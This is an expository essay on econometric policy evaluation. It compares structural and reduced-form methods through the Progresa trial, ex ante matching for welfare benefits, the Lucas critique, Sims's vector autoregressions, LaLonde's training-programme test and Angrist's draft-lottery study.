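# Can Estimated Preferences Predict Behaviour Under New Policies? The Structural and Reduced-Form Debate

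## How estimated preferences are used to predict an untried policy

Economists use two approaches, structural and reduced-form, to find out how a policy changes what people and firms do. A structural researcher estimates what people want and what limits them, then works out what they would choose under different rules. A reduced-form researcher measures how behaviour changed when the rules did change, ideally in an experiment, without establishing why. Economists have argued over the two approaches for decades, most sharply about policies that no government has tried, because the reduced-form researcher then has no past change to measure.

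Mexico's Progresa programme began in 1997 and paid rural families for each child who attended school regularly. To evaluate it, the government ran a randomized controlled trial, in which 506 villages were randomly assigned either to get the programme or to serve as controls. After a year, attendance was 5 to 15 percentage points higher in the programme villages, depending on the children's age and sex, according to *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023), a survey of work that combines trials with structural models. That difference is a reduced-form estimate, which measures an effect without explaining how parents decide whether to send their children to school.

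A counterfactual is what would happen under some other arrangement, for instance attendance in the same villages had the payments been half as large. *Econometric Causality* (Heckman, 2023) traces economists' working notion of a cause to Alfred Marshall's *ceteris paribus* clause of 1890, in which one thing varies while the others are held constant. External validity is the extent to which a finding holds for people, places or times other than those studied; an effect measured in Mexican villages may not hold in Mexico City. A quantity is point-identified if unlimited data of the kind at hand, together with the researcher's assumptions, would determine its exact value. With enough villages, the trial would determine the average effect of the payments that families actually received, but it would not by itself determine the effect of payments half that size.

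A utility function assigns a number to each outcome a person could choose, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers. If a mother keeps her son in school although he could earn 500 pesos a month, the school outcome must have the higher number. A structural model combines such preferences with the constraints people face, so that a researcher can solve it again under new rules. For example, if parents in the model weigh a child's wage against his schooling, the researcher can add a larger school payment to the family's budget and solve for their new choice. The model need not assume that people are rational. *The Limits of Inference with Theory* (Rust, 2014) quotes the economist Jacob Marschak's broad 1953 definition of a structure as a set of relations for behaviour, institutions and technology, plus the probability distribution of whatever the researcher cannot observe. Many economists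 also require that the model's parameters stay the same when policy changes (policy invariance), a requirement that Robert Lucas's 1976 critique made famous. Invariance is always relative to a particular change, and Heckman notes that a regression coefficient can be structural for some manipulations and not for others.

### Three tasks

Heckman and Vytlacil (2005), in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects, and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, name three central tasks of economics: evaluating the effects of policies, forecasting those effects in new environments, and predicting the effects of policies never tried. People often fail to distinguish these tasks, and a method that is excellent for one may be useless for another.

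Ex post evaluation measures what a past policy did. Its main concern is internal validity, meaning confidence that the measured difference is an effect of the policy. DiNardo and Lee (2010), in *Program Evaluation and Research Designs*, observe that this confidence comes from knowing how people ended up inside or outside the programme, which a trial determines by design. The researcher does not have to assume a particular model of behaviour. No parameter has to be policy-invariant, because the analysis contains no mechanism that a policy could change.

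It is harder to predict whether the programme would have the same effect if a government widened eligibility, ran it nationally instead of locally, or ran it today instead of twenty years ago. DiNardo and Lee class these as ex ante, or forecasting, questions and warn that even a good trial may be a poor basis for forecasting the effect of a scaled-up programme. Still, the researcher has a measured effect to start from and can ask how the new population differs from the old one.

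A reduced-form evaluation compares people who had a programme with people who did not, so it cannot estimate the effect of a programme that nobody has had. DiNardo and Lee explicitly exclude such programmes from their chapter. Even where a trial exists, it usually tested only one version, because varying the design is expensive. To predict the effect of a new policy, a researcher therefore has to find choices people made under the old rules that resemble the ones they would face under the new rules.

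### A welfare benefit that nobody has received

Suppose a government with no welfare programme is considering a benefit for unmarried mothers who do not work outside the home. Todd and Wolpin use this case to show how much a researcher can predict without data on recipients. A woman has a wage offer w and other income y. Her utility depends on her consumption, on whether she works, and on a personal taste for time at home that the researcher cannot observe. Today she can consume y if she stays at home and y + w if she works. A benefit b would raise what she can consume at home to y + b and leave what she can consume at work at y + w.

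The same pair of amounts can arise without any programme. A woman whose other income is y + b and whose wage offer is w − b consumes y + b at home. If she works she consumes (y + b) + (w − b), which is y + w. She already faces the choice that the first woman would face under the programme. With y = 100, w = 300 and b = 80, the figures are these:

| | Other income | Wage offer | Benefit | Consumes at home | Consumes if working |
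|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman today | 100 | 300 | none | 100 | 400 |
| The same woman under the programme | 100 | 300 | 80 | 180 | 400 |
| Her match, with no programme | 180 | 220 | none | 180 | 400 |

The researcher predicts the benefit's effect by a kind of matching. Each woman in a survey from before the programme is matched with women who have the same number of children, but whose other income is b higher and whose wage offer is b lower. The researcher subtracts the first woman's actual employment (one if she works, zero if not) from the share of her matches who work, then averages the differences over the sample. In an invented example, 70% of women with other income of 100 and a wage offer of 300 work, compared with 60% of women with other income of 180 and a wage offer of 220. A benefit of 80 should then lower employment in the first group by ten percentage points.

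This calculation does not use a formula for utility. Whatever function describes these women's preferences, two women with the same tastes and the same pair of consumption levels will make the same choice, so the researcher only has to look up what the second one did. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, worked out the method for several kinds of programme. A school subsidy like Progresa's has the same algebra: a family with income y and a child who could earn w, offered a payment τ for attendance, faces the same choice as an unsubsidized family with income y + τ whose child could earn w − τ. The prediction would still be possible if schooling were free for everyone and its price never varied in the data, because the wage a child gives up is a cost of going to school.

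The method requires, first, that preferences be stable. The programme may change a woman's budget, but it must not change what she wants or how she feels about her options.

The method also requires unobserved tastes to be independent of income and wages. Researchers cannot match women on tastes that surveys don't record, so the group with 180 and 220 must contain the same mix of tastes as the group with 100 and 300. This could easily fail, because women who care a great deal about being at home may have trained less for paid work and so have lower wage offers. The matched group would then contain too many of them, and the method would overstate the fall in employment.

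Finally, the data must include comparable women. In our example, a woman with a wage offer of 60 would need a match with a wage offer of minus 20, and no survey contains one. (We can still predict her choice from theory if she likes both money and time at home, because staying at home with the benefit of 80 gives her more of both.) Matches become scarcer as a proposed policy moves further from existing circumstances. Todd and Wolpin tried the method on Progresa's control group to compare its predictions with the trial's results. Every child had a match at half the actual subsidy, but 10 to 11% had none at the actual subsidy, and 37 to 64%, depending on age and sex, had none at one and a half times the subsidy.

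Matching is also difficult in practice because it requires data on the wage offers people turned down, and surveys tend to record only the wages they accepted. For the school subsidy, Todd and Wolpin deal with this by assuming a particular statistical distribution for wage offers, while still assuming no formula for utility.

### Stigma

In Todd and Wolpin's extended version, a woman who claims the benefit suffers a fixed loss of utility, which they call stigma. She now has three options: work, stay at home and claim, or stay at home and not claim.

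Suppose the humiliation is as bad for her as losing 50. Claiming 80 is then worth only 30 to her, so the right match is a woman with other income of 130 and a wage offer of 270. If the humiliation is as bad as losing 90, she will never claim, and the programme won't change her choice. The original method always matches her to a woman with other income of 180 and a wage offer of 220, so it predicts too large a fall in employment.

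A researcher with data only from before the programme cannot correct this. Nobody has yet had a benefit to claim, so the existing choices are equally consistent with any level of stigma, and the size of the effect is not point-identified, however many people are surveyed. Once some women have been offered the benefit, the researcher can estimate the stigma from the share of eligible women who decline it. The records must classify eligibility correctly, because women wrongly counted as eligible would look like women too ashamed to claim. Even then, predicting the effect of a different benefit requires assuming that the stigma would stay the same.

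Todd and Wolpin point out that the method still works even if a subsidy gives people a warm glow, as long as the glow adds the same amount to utility whatever they choose. The glow then cancels out when the options are compared. Stigma affects the comparison because it attaches only to the option of claiming.

### When no match exists

Sometimes the difficulty is the shape of the new budget. Todd and Wolpin give the example of a child who can go to school, work, or do neither. Without a subsidy, a family has the same money whether the child is at school or idle at home. With a subsidy, the family has more money if the child is at school. No unsubsidized family, rich or poor, has faced those options, so none can serve as a match.

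A benefit tapered against earnings, one that shrinks as the recipient earns more, runs into the same trouble once women can choose their hours. Keep y = 100 and b = 80, let a full-time job pay 300 and a half-time job 150, and let the benefit fall by 50 for every 100 earned. A woman who does not work has 180. Half-time work brings 150 and cuts the benefit from 80 to 5, which leaves her with 255. Full-time work wipes out the benefit, and she has 400. The first half-day of work is worth 75 to her and the second 145. But a woman with a constant hourly wage and no programme gains the same amount from each half-day, whatever her wage. (If the only choice were between working and not working, a match would still exist, because any two consumption levels can be written as some other income plus some wage.)

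To go further, the researcher has to write utility down as a formula with a few unknown numbers in it, a parametric model. The baseline form in Todd and Wolpin's survey is

U = C + αL + λCL,

where C is consumption, L is time at home, α is the woman's taste for that time, and λ allows the taste to grow or shrink with consumption. Take a woman with α = 200 and λ = 0.2, and set L at 1 for no work, one half for half-time work and 0 for full-time work. Without the programme her utility is 320 at home, 375 in half-time work and 400 in full-time work, so she works full time. With the tapered benefit the three values become 416, 380.5 and 400, and she stays at home.

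The researcher can estimate λ and the spread of α from choices made before the programme, then put any benefit and any taper into the formula. This requires extra assumptions, usually that unobserved tastes and wages follow a normal distribution and that some variable shifts wages without shifting tastes. The prediction also depends on the formula itself. The way the equation is written makes half a day at home count for half as much as a whole day, other things equal, and no woman in the old data chose among 180, 255 and 400.

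### Choices that unfold over years

So far, each woman has made only one decision. Many policies affect repeated decisions in which each choice affects later options, such as whether to stay in school, change jobs or retire. For these, economists use a dynamic discrete choice model, in which a person repeatedly picks one of several actions and weighs present payoffs against future ones.

The state, s, is everything that matters for the decision at that moment, including passing tastes that the person knows and the researcher does not. The action, a, is what she picks. The transition law, P, gives the probability of each next state s′ after that action. The discount factor, β, says how much a payoff one period away counts today; at 0.95, a payoff of 100 next year is worth 95 now. The value of being in a state is then

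V(s) = max over a of { u(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) },

where u is the immediate payoff and the sum runs over all possible next states. In words, a person picks the action with the best total of present payoff and discounted expected future value, on the understanding that she will go on choosing well later.

Suppose a fourteen-year-old can either work or attend school. Work is worth 60 this year and leads to a position worth 100 next year, while school is worth nothing this year and leads to a position worth 160 next year. With a discount factor of 0.95, work is worth 155 in total and school 152, so he works. A payment of 10 for attending school raises its total to 162, so he switches to school. With a discount factor of 0.5, work is worth 110 and school only 90 even with the payment, so he still works. Two researchers who disagree only about the discount factor can therefore make different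 predictions about whether the same subsidy will lead him to choose school.

Todd and Wolpin describe several models of Progresa, including one by Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago in which a child chooses between school and work every year from age 6 to 17. The state includes the child's age, past attendance, parental background and distance to a secondary school. After age 17, the child receives a final payoff that depends on the years of schooling completed. To predict the effect of a new payment schedule, a researcher adds the payments to the value of attending in the relevant grades, keeps the estimated tastes fixed, and solves the model again from the last year backwards. Payments in later grades affect earlier decisions because they raise the value of reaching those grades. The researcher must also specify whether families anticipated the new policy. Most studies assume they did not.

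Todd and Wolpin built a model of the same programme in which parents decide for all their children together, and used it to redesign the payments. Nearly every child attends grades three to five anyway, so paying for attendance in those grades adds little schooling. They calculated that dropping those payments and raising the ones for grades six to nine by about 45% would cost roughly the same per family. The share of girls completing ninth grade would rise by 3.4 percentage points, while the share of children completing at least sixth grade would fall slightly. All eligible families in the treatment villages had faced the same payment schedule, so comparing treatment and control villages could not have produced these estimates.

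## Why a change of policy can break an estimated relationship

When Todd and Wolpin redesigned Progresa's payments, they held parents' tastes fixed but let parents' decisions change. The reasoning for this goes back to the 1940s, when economists were trying to explain why equations that fitted past data well often failed on new data.

In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo compared the problem to testing a car. A driver on a flat, dry road can work out very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the accelerator's position, and can then drive at whatever speed he likes. But this relationship will fail if the road becomes steep or a part of the engine wears out, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics will still hold. Haavelmo called this property autonomy, a term he took from his fellow Norwegian Ragnar Frisch. A relationship is more autonomous if it would still hold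 after more kinds of change in the rest of the system.

A relationship can be stable for decades without being autonomous. If nobody has ever driven the car uphill, the driver's table of pedal positions and speeds will have been accurate so far, but it will be wrong when the car climbs a hill. An economist with only past data cannot tell a highly autonomous relationship from one that nothing has yet disturbed. Haavelmo thought that finding autonomous relationships took intuition and factual knowledge, and he called it an art.

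Economists at the Cowles Commission, a research institute based in Chicago from 1939 to 1955, built a research programme on this idea. They described an economy with a system of equations, one for each kind of behaviour, such as how much consumers buy at each price and how much firms supply. A researcher can solve such a system to find how prices and sales depend on outside influences like the weather. If consumers' behaviour changes, the whole solution changes, but the equation for firms still holds. The Cowles economists therefore wanted to estimate each equation separately, so they could replace one and keep the rest.

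### A monopolist and a tax

Jacob Marschak, who had directed the Commission, asked in 1953 how much of such a system a government really needs to know. He discussed a monopolist who pays a tax on each unit sold. In an example with invented numbers, the firm can sell q units at a price of 20 − q, each unit costs 4 to make, and the tax is t. Its profit is (20 − q − 4 − t)q, which is largest when

q = (16 − t)/2.

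If the tax has always been 2, a researcher can see only that the firm sells 7 units at a price of 13. This is enough to predict next year's sales if the tax stays at 2. If the tax had varied, she could have plotted sales against the tax, found that each extra unit of tax lowers sales by half a unit, and predicted the effect of other taxes without knowing anything about demand or costs. She can't do this with a constant tax, but if she knows the demand curve and the unit cost, she can solve the firm's problem again for a tax of 6. The firm will sell 5 units at a price of 15, and the government will collect 30 instead of 14.

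She could manage with less. Suppose she knows only that the price falls by one for every extra unit sold. Sales must then be half of some number minus the tax, and because the firm sells 7 units at a tax of 2, that number must be 16. A firm facing a price of 30 − q with a unit cost of 14 would sell exactly as much and pay exactly as much tax, though it would charge more, so she doesn't need to know which of the two firms she is dealing with. Past changes in cost would also do. The firm reacts to a rise of 4 in its unit cost just as it would to a rise of 4 in the tax, so if its cost was once 8, it was already selling 5 units then. (Todd and Wolpin match women on income and wages by the same logic.)

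Marschak argued that many policy questions require only certain combinations of a model's parameters, and that researchers should work out which combinations they need before trying to estimate every parameter. Economists now call this Marschak's maxim, and some have used it to derive welfare formulas that do not require a full model.

The knowledge a researcher needs also depends on the policy. Suppose the government caps the price at 12. The firm will sell 8 units whether the tax is 2 or 6, because each of those units still brings in more than it costs. A researcher who knew demand and cost would predict this correctly, but one who had only measured the old response to the tax would not, however accurate the measurement. If the government banned advertising instead, demand might shift and both researchers could be wrong. In 1962 Leonid Hurwicz made this dependence part of the definition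 of structure by calling an equation structural only relative to a specified set of changes that leave it intact.

### Spending out of temporary and permanent income

By the 1970s, economists were using large statistical models of whole economies to compare government policies. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, accepted that these models forecast the next few quarters well, but argued that they were useless for predicting the effects of a different policy. Their equations described the decisions people made when they expected the old policy to continue.

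His simplest example is household spending. In Milton Friedman's theory, a family's consumption depends on its permanent income, the constant yearly amount that would be worth as much as the income it expects to receive. Suppose the interest rate r is 5%, income fluctuates around a usual level, and a share ρ of any departure from that level carries over to the next year. With ρ = 0.5, an extra 100 this year means an extra 50 next year, 25 the year after, and so on. Discounted at 5%, these amounts are worth about 191 today, enough to pay for about 9 of extra consumption every year from now on.

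In general, an extra unit of income has a present value of (1 + r)/(1 + r − ρ), and a family can spend a fraction r/(1 + r) of any lump sum each year for ever. Multiplying the two gives the rise in consumption per unit of extra income:

r/(1 + r − ρ).

At an interest rate of 5%, the response varies enormously:

| Share of extra income that lasts into the next year (ρ) | Rise in consumption when income rises by 100 |
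|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 33 |
| 1 | 100 |

A researcher who regresses consumption on income in an economy with ρ = 0.5 will find a coefficient of 0.09. If the government then cuts taxes permanently by 100 a year, she will predict that each family spends 9 more, but each will spend 100 more. In an economy where families have the same tastes but all income changes have been permanent, she would find a coefficient of 1. She would then expect families to spend all of a one-off rebate of 100, but they would spend about 5 of it in the first year.

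Lucas used a more complicated income process, in which families' best estimate of their permanent income is a weighted average of present and past incomes. If the government announces a permanent supplement to income, families raise their spending by the full amount at once. The old equation implies a slow rise, because the supplement enters the average only gradually. This error eventually disappears, but if the supplement grows every year, the forecast can stay wrong for ever.

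Lucas found a large effect for business investment too. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of investment tax credits assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But firms that know a credit is temporary have a reason to invest before it ends. Lucas calculated that a credit typically absent for five years and then available for one would raise firms' desired stock of equipment about 4.5 times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's method implied. His calculation assumes that firms can reach the desired stock within a year, and he thought more realistic delays would probably lower the figure somewhat.

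Inflation was the example that mattered most to policy. Unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and some economists concluded that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's model, sellers produce more when their own prices rise faster than they think prices in general are rising. If they expect inflation of 2% and it turns out to be 4%, they mistake part of the general rise for stronger demand for their own goods and produce more. Once they come to expect 4%, output returns to its trend. An economist with data from a period when inflation averaged 2% would find a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but it would disappear when a government tried to exploit it.

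### The part played by expectations

In the consumption example, a structural researcher can avoid the mistake by putting the new policy's ρ into the formula. But families act on the ρ they expect, which may differ from the true one. If they wrongly believe that a permanent tax cut will last only a year, they will spend 5 instead of 100. A researcher who knew their tastes exactly but used the true ρ would overpredict their spending by a factor of twenty.

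Lucas dealt with this by assuming rational expectations, a term John Muth had introduced for forecasts that use the true probabilities. The assumption lets a researcher derive people's expectations from the policy itself, without asking them. It is plausible only if people understand the policy. Lucas thought that when governments change policy without any announced pattern, no model can predict how people will respond. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

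### What the argument proves

He assumes that the equations of an economic model describe people's best decisions, and that the best decision depends on what people expect to happen. A policy that changes what people expect can therefore change the equations, so researchers cannot assume that an estimated decision rule will still hold under a new policy.

The argument leaves open how large the change will be. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017), a history of the Keynesian replies, shows that several economists Lucas criticized agreed with him in principle but doubted that the problem mattered much in practice. Franco Modigliani said that his objection was "not one of principles, but of applications". Edmond Malinvaud argued that people notice a policy change only when it affects them directly. A younger group, including Alan Blinder and Olivier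 Blanchard, tested whether the parameters of Keynesian models had shifted during the 1970s and concluded that the instability Lucas predicted had not occurred. They blamed the decade's combination of inflation and unemployment on supply shocks, which a modeller could add to the existing equations.

The Keynesians' point is fair. A family that hardly looks ahead will spend about the same share of a rebate under any tax system, so an equation that is wrong in principle may still be accurate enough to use. But we can only find out whether it is by comparing the old estimates with what people did after each policy change.

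Lucas's argument also does not prove that estimated preferences are invariant. He held tastes constant by assumption in his examples, but a change in decision rules does not imply that tastes stay the same. Haavelmo had already considered a consumer who feels differently about a good after a price change has led him to buy more of it. This consumer has definite preferences at any moment, and a researcher could use them to predict his response to the next price change. His preferences are different after that change, so the old estimates no longer predict his behaviour.

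Cooley and LeRoy (1985), in *Atheoretical Macroeconometrics*, call a parameter deep if the person building the model is prepared to assume that it does not depend on the other deep parameters. Tastes and technology are their standard examples, because a new production method need not change what people want. Calling a parameter deep therefore reflects the modeller's assumption, which can be wrong.

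### Policy changes that people already expect

Christopher Sims objected that a policy change would not surprise rational people in the way Lucas's argument seems to require. Marcellino and Salmon (2002) explain in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique* that, in Sims's view, people know that governments change their policies and allow for this when they plan. A new policy is then one more draw from a process they already understand, so they have no reason to change their decision rules.

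Suppose half of past tax cuts were permanent, the other half lasted a year, and families could never tell at the time which kind they were getting. On average, a cut of 100 justifies about 52 of extra spending, so families spend about 52 more each time. A researcher who has measured this response can predict the immediate effect of the next cut, whether it turns out to be permanent or temporary.

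This works only while families cannot tell the difference. If the government credibly announces that the next cut is permanent, they will spend the full 100, and the researcher's estimate will be wrong by almost half. Sims's objection therefore helps justify predictions about policies that people see as similar to those they have lived with, but it does little to justify predictions about programmes they recognize as new, which interest structural econometricians most.

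Marcellino and Salmon also object that Lucas does not explain why the government changes its rule, and that his families and firms, who are supposed to plan rationally for the future, have apparently never considered that it might. They suggest that people may prefer robust rules, which work tolerably well under many policies, to a rule that is ideal for one. For example, a family that always saves a tenth of any extra income will not change its behaviour when the tax system changes. They acknowledge that whether many families are like this is an empirical question.

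The structural method has a related problem. Cooley and LeRoy distinguish between asking how an economy would behave if its central bank had always followed a certain rule and asking what would happen if the bank adopted that rule at a given date. Governments usually need an answer to the second, but a researcher who solves a model in which everyone takes the new rule for granted has answered the first. The people in such a model treat the rule as permanent, even though the researcher is studying it because the government might change it. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports that Cooley, LeRoy and Neil Raymon used this kind of reasoning to argue that the method Lucas favoured was open to his own critique.

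### Doing without theory

Heckman (1999) writes in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* that by the mid-1960s economists widely saw the Cowles programme as an intellectual success but an empirical failure. Sims thought that the assumptions economists used to distinguish one equation from another were not credible. He proposed using vector autoregressions, in which a researcher regresses every variable on the past values of all the variables and uses almost no theory. His best-known model had six variables, including money, output and unemployment, and used four quarters of past values for each.

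Cooley and LeRoy accept using these models to forecast, but object to using them to predict the effects of policy, because very different economies can produce identical data. Suppose that money and income, measured as departures from their averages, each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. In one possible economy, the central bank sets the money supply at random and each extra unit of money raises income by half a unit. In another, income varies for reasons unrelated to money, and the bank supplies half a unit of money for each extra unit of income. If the shocks are normally distributed, we could not distinguish between these economies with any amount of data on money and income. Yet if the bank decides to add one unit of money, income rises by half a unit in the first economy and does not change in the second.

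Sims hoped to settle such questions by testing statistically whether past income helps predict money. If it did not, he was willing to treat money as the cause. But in our example neither variable depends on its own past or the other's, so past income does not help predict money in either economy, and both pass the test. So a researcher needs some knowledge from outside the data, perhaps about how the central bank makes decisions.

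Cooley and LeRoy recommend using a simpler method instead of a structural model when it can answer the question, because it requires fewer assumptions. Marschak gave similar advice. They also agree with Sims that the assumptions behind many existing models were spurious. They show that predicting a policy's effect requires some causal assumption, but a researcher must still find one that is true.

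### When an estimated taste is something else

Many macroeconomists tried to meet Lucas's critique by giving their models microfoundations, which means deriving each equation from the choices of people and firms who are doing the best they can. Critics replied that the parameters labelled as preferences in these models may still depend on policy, so the models can fail for the same reason as the equations they replaced.

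The welfare model from the previous section shows how this could happen. The woman had a taste for time at home of α = 200. Suppose that 50 of this is really the cost of the childminder she would have to pay if she worked full time. A researcher could not detect this error using surveys from before the programme, because a woman who dislikes leaving her children and a woman who dislikes paying for childcare make the same choices. The error does not affect predictions of how a cash benefit changes whether she works full time or not at all, as long as childcare costs stay the same. But if the government makes childcare free, her apparent taste falls to 150, and a researcher who has held it at 200 will underestimate how many women take jobs.

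The researcher could fix this problem by collecting data on childcare costs. But she can never be sure that α doesn't also reflect something else, such as a long bus journey or a husband's disapproval, and each of these might respond to some policy. So writing down an optimization problem doesn't make its parameters invariant. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer later found that some forward-looking models of the kind Lucas had inspired were less stable across changes in monetary policy than the backward-looking ones he had criticized. Heckman, who defends the structural approach, judged in 1999 that economic data had so far yielded few stable structural parameters, for individuals or for whole economies.

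## The case for research design over modelling assumptions, and the replies

Lucas and his critics disagreed about whether an estimate would still hold after a change of policy. By the early 1980s, many economists doubted that the estimates were right in the first place. In *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) complained that published results depended on assumptions he called whimsical, because a researcher could just as well have made different ones.

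Leamer's main example was the death penalty. Isaac Ehrlich had concluded in 1975, from 35 years of American data, that executions deter murder, and the Supreme Court cited his paper when it allowed executions to resume in 1976. Ehrlich had to choose which years to include, which other influences on murder to control for and whether to use logarithms. Critics noticed that the deterrent effect seemed to depend on including the 1960s, when executions fell sharply and murders rose, perhaps for unrelated reasons. Leamer re-estimated the effect with many sets of control variables and judged the evidence for deterrence fragile at best, though Ehrlich disputed this.

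Leamer proposed that researchers report the whole range of estimates they get from different sets of controls, a method called extreme bounds analysis. McAleer, Pagan and Volker (1985), in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, objected that the bounds are arbitrary in much the same way as the selective reporting they were meant to replace, because the researcher still chooses which variables to try.

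A result can also hold up across thousands of such variations without being evidence of a cause. Angrist and Pischke (2010), in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, mention an economist who ran two million regressions to find which characteristics of countries are reliably associated with economic growth. The share of the population that is Confucian had a very reliable association. They find this result no more credible than the death-penalty regressions, because nobody had explained why the Confucian share differed between countries or what else differed with it.

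### LaLonde's test

LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, tested economists' methods against the results of a randomized experiment. In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration gave temporary jobs to Americans who had great trouble finding work: women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. They worked in small crews, for example at a petrol station or a printing shop, for 9 to 18 months and then had to find ordinary jobs. The organizers chose at random which qualified applicants got a place. Afterwards, female participants earned $851 a year more than women in the control group, and male participants earned $886 more than men in the control group (all amounts are in 1982 dollars).

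LaLonde then set the control group aside and did what an economist without a trial would have done. He compared the trainees with people from national surveys, and adjusted for the differences between them using the standard methods of the time. The table gives his estimates of the programme's effect on yearly earnings with the real control group and with household heads from one of the surveys:

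| Method | Men, control group | Men, survey | Women, control group | Women, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in earnings after the programme | 886 | −15,578 | 851 | −3,357 |
| The same, adjusted for age, schooling and race | 798 | −8,067 | 861 | −2,143 |
| Difference in earnings growth | 847 | 425 | 833 | 3,097 |
| Adjusted for earlier earnings, age, schooling and race | 802 | −2,119 | 864 | 1,354 |
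| Adjusted for all observed variables | 662 | −1,228 | 854 | 1,664 |

The choice of method hardly changes the estimates that use the control group, but an economist using the survey instead could have reported that the programme raised women's earnings by $3,000 or lowered them by $2,000, depending on the method. For men, the raw comparison gives an absurd estimate because the men in the survey had earned about $19,000 in 1975 and the trainees about $3,000, but even the most thorough adjustment gives an estimate with the wrong sign.

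An economist would have rejected some of these estimates after a common check, which is to apply the same method to earnings from before the programme, when its effect must have been zero. But LaLonde found that this check could reject good estimates and pass bad ones. When he compared the trainees with survey women who had been on welfare in 1975, he got an effect of $870, which is almost exactly right. Yet the two groups' earnings already differed by about $1,500 in 1975, so an economist would have thrown the estimate out. He then narrowed the comparison group to women who were also out of work in 1976. Their 1975 earnings were within about $100 of the trainees', so the comparison passed the check, but the estimated effect was $2,915, more than three times the true one.

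LaLonde also tried one of James Heckman's methods, which models both who joins a programme and what they earn. In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2025) report that its estimates came somewhat closer to the experimental result, but that LaLonde still found a "considerable range of imprecise estimates".

Imbens and Xu also tried modern methods on a subset of the men for whom two years of earlier earnings are available, where the trial gives an effect of $1,794. These methods discard people who have no close counterpart in the other group. With a comparison group from one survey, their estimates cluster around the trial's. But when Imbens and Xu applied the same methods to earnings in 1975, before the training started, they found large negative "effects". With another survey, the estimates were negative where the trial gave a small positive effect, although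 the samples were small enough for this to be chance. Imbens and Xu suspect that the success with the first survey gave researchers false confidence, and they advise anyone without a trial to begin by finding out how people came to get the treatment.

These are all tests of whether a method can recover the effect of a past programme on its participants. LaLonde did not test predictions about a different programme, and most of his estimators were regressions with no model of how people choose. But his results still cast doubt on structural work that relies on similar surveys. If a man earns little, a researcher has to decide whether he had a bad year, lacks skills or does not want to work more. A wrong decision will distort both the estimated preferences and the estimated programme effect.

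### Assumptions that a researcher can check

Angrist and Pischke conclude that economists should look for situations in which people receive a treatment at random, or nearly so. They call this a design-based approach and credit it with making labour economics, public finance and development economics far more credible than they were when Leamer wrote.

Angrist and Pischke think that both Ehrlich and his critics overlooked the main problem with his study. Ehrlich knew that executions might affect the murder rate and that a high murder rate might lead to more executions. To separate the two effects, he used instrumental variables, which must change the number of executions without affecting murder in any other way. His included the size of the population, the share that was not white and past spending on police. He didn't explain why any of these would meet that condition, and his critics mostly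 argued about logarithms and sample years. Angrist and Pischke prefer John Donohue and Justin Wolfers's comparison of the United States with Canada. Murder rates in the two countries moved roughly in parallel for half a century, even when American policy on the death penalty changed abruptly. They admit that only a large deterrent effect would stand out against the yearly fluctuations.

They argue that a good design makes clear what could go wrong, so that others can check for it. Israeli schools, for example, cap classes at 40 pupils, so a year group of 39 usually stays in one large class, while a year group of 41 is split into two small ones. If families on either side of the cap are otherwise alike, any jump in test scores must come from class size, and Angrist and Victor Lavy found that scores were higher in the smaller classes. A researcher can check whether the families are alike by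 comparing their incomes and education. When two economists did this in Chile, where the cap is 45, they found wealthier families were more common just above it, so the method would have given a wrong answer there.

In *Structural vs. Atheoretic Approaches to Econometrics*, Keane replies that all empirical work depends on assumptions about behaviour, and that structural researchers merely state theirs. Rust (2010) agrees in *Comments on "Structural vs. Atheoretic Approaches to Econometrics"*. He points out that economists who match participants with similar non-participants assume that nothing unobserved affects both the decision to take part and the result. He finds this less believable than what models like Heckman's assume about unobserved differences, because those models at least allow for such influences.

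Assumptions are not all equally doubtful, though Keane and Rust are right that nobody can do without them. If a lottery decides who gets a treatment, we know that the winners were not systematically more ambitious than the losers beforehand. We usually have no comparable reason to believe a researcher who assumes that ambition follows a normal distribution.

### What a draft lottery measures

Keane tests his claim on a case that many economists consider ideal. During the Vietnam War, the United States assigned each young man a number from 1 to 365 by drawing birth dates at random. Men with numbers below a ceiling (95 in 1972) were eligible for the draft, and the army took about 15% of them after various tests. In 1990 Angrist used the lottery as an instrument to measure how military service affected earnings in the early 1980s. He divided the difference in average earnings between eligible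 and ineligible men by the difference in the share who served. He estimated that service lowered white men's earnings by about 15% and had no effect on black men's.

The calculation assumes that a man's lottery number affected his earnings only by changing whether he served. Keane gives several reasons to doubt this. A man with a low number might have stayed in college to avoid the draft. Another might have put less effort into his career because he expected the army to interrupt it, and then earned less later even if he was never called. Angrist tested whether lottery numbers were related to earnings other than through service and found no sign that they were. But fear of the draft rises with the chance of being drafted, so a test of this kind can hardly separate the effect of that fear from the effect of serving.

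Even if the assumption holds, the result may differ from the average effect of service. In Keane's numerical example, every man would earn 100 as a civilian. One man in five would earn 120 after serving, and these men volunteer whatever their lottery number. The others would earn 80 after serving, and they serve only if drafted. The army drafts a fifth of those eligible.

Among eligible men, 36% serve and average earnings are 100.8. Among ineligible men, 20% serve and average earnings are 104. Dividing the difference in earnings, −3.2, by the difference in service, 0.16, gives an effect of −20. But the average effect across all men is −12, because a fifth of them would gain 20 from serving and the rest would lose 20. The calculation leaves out the fifth who gain because they volunteer whether or not they are eligible.

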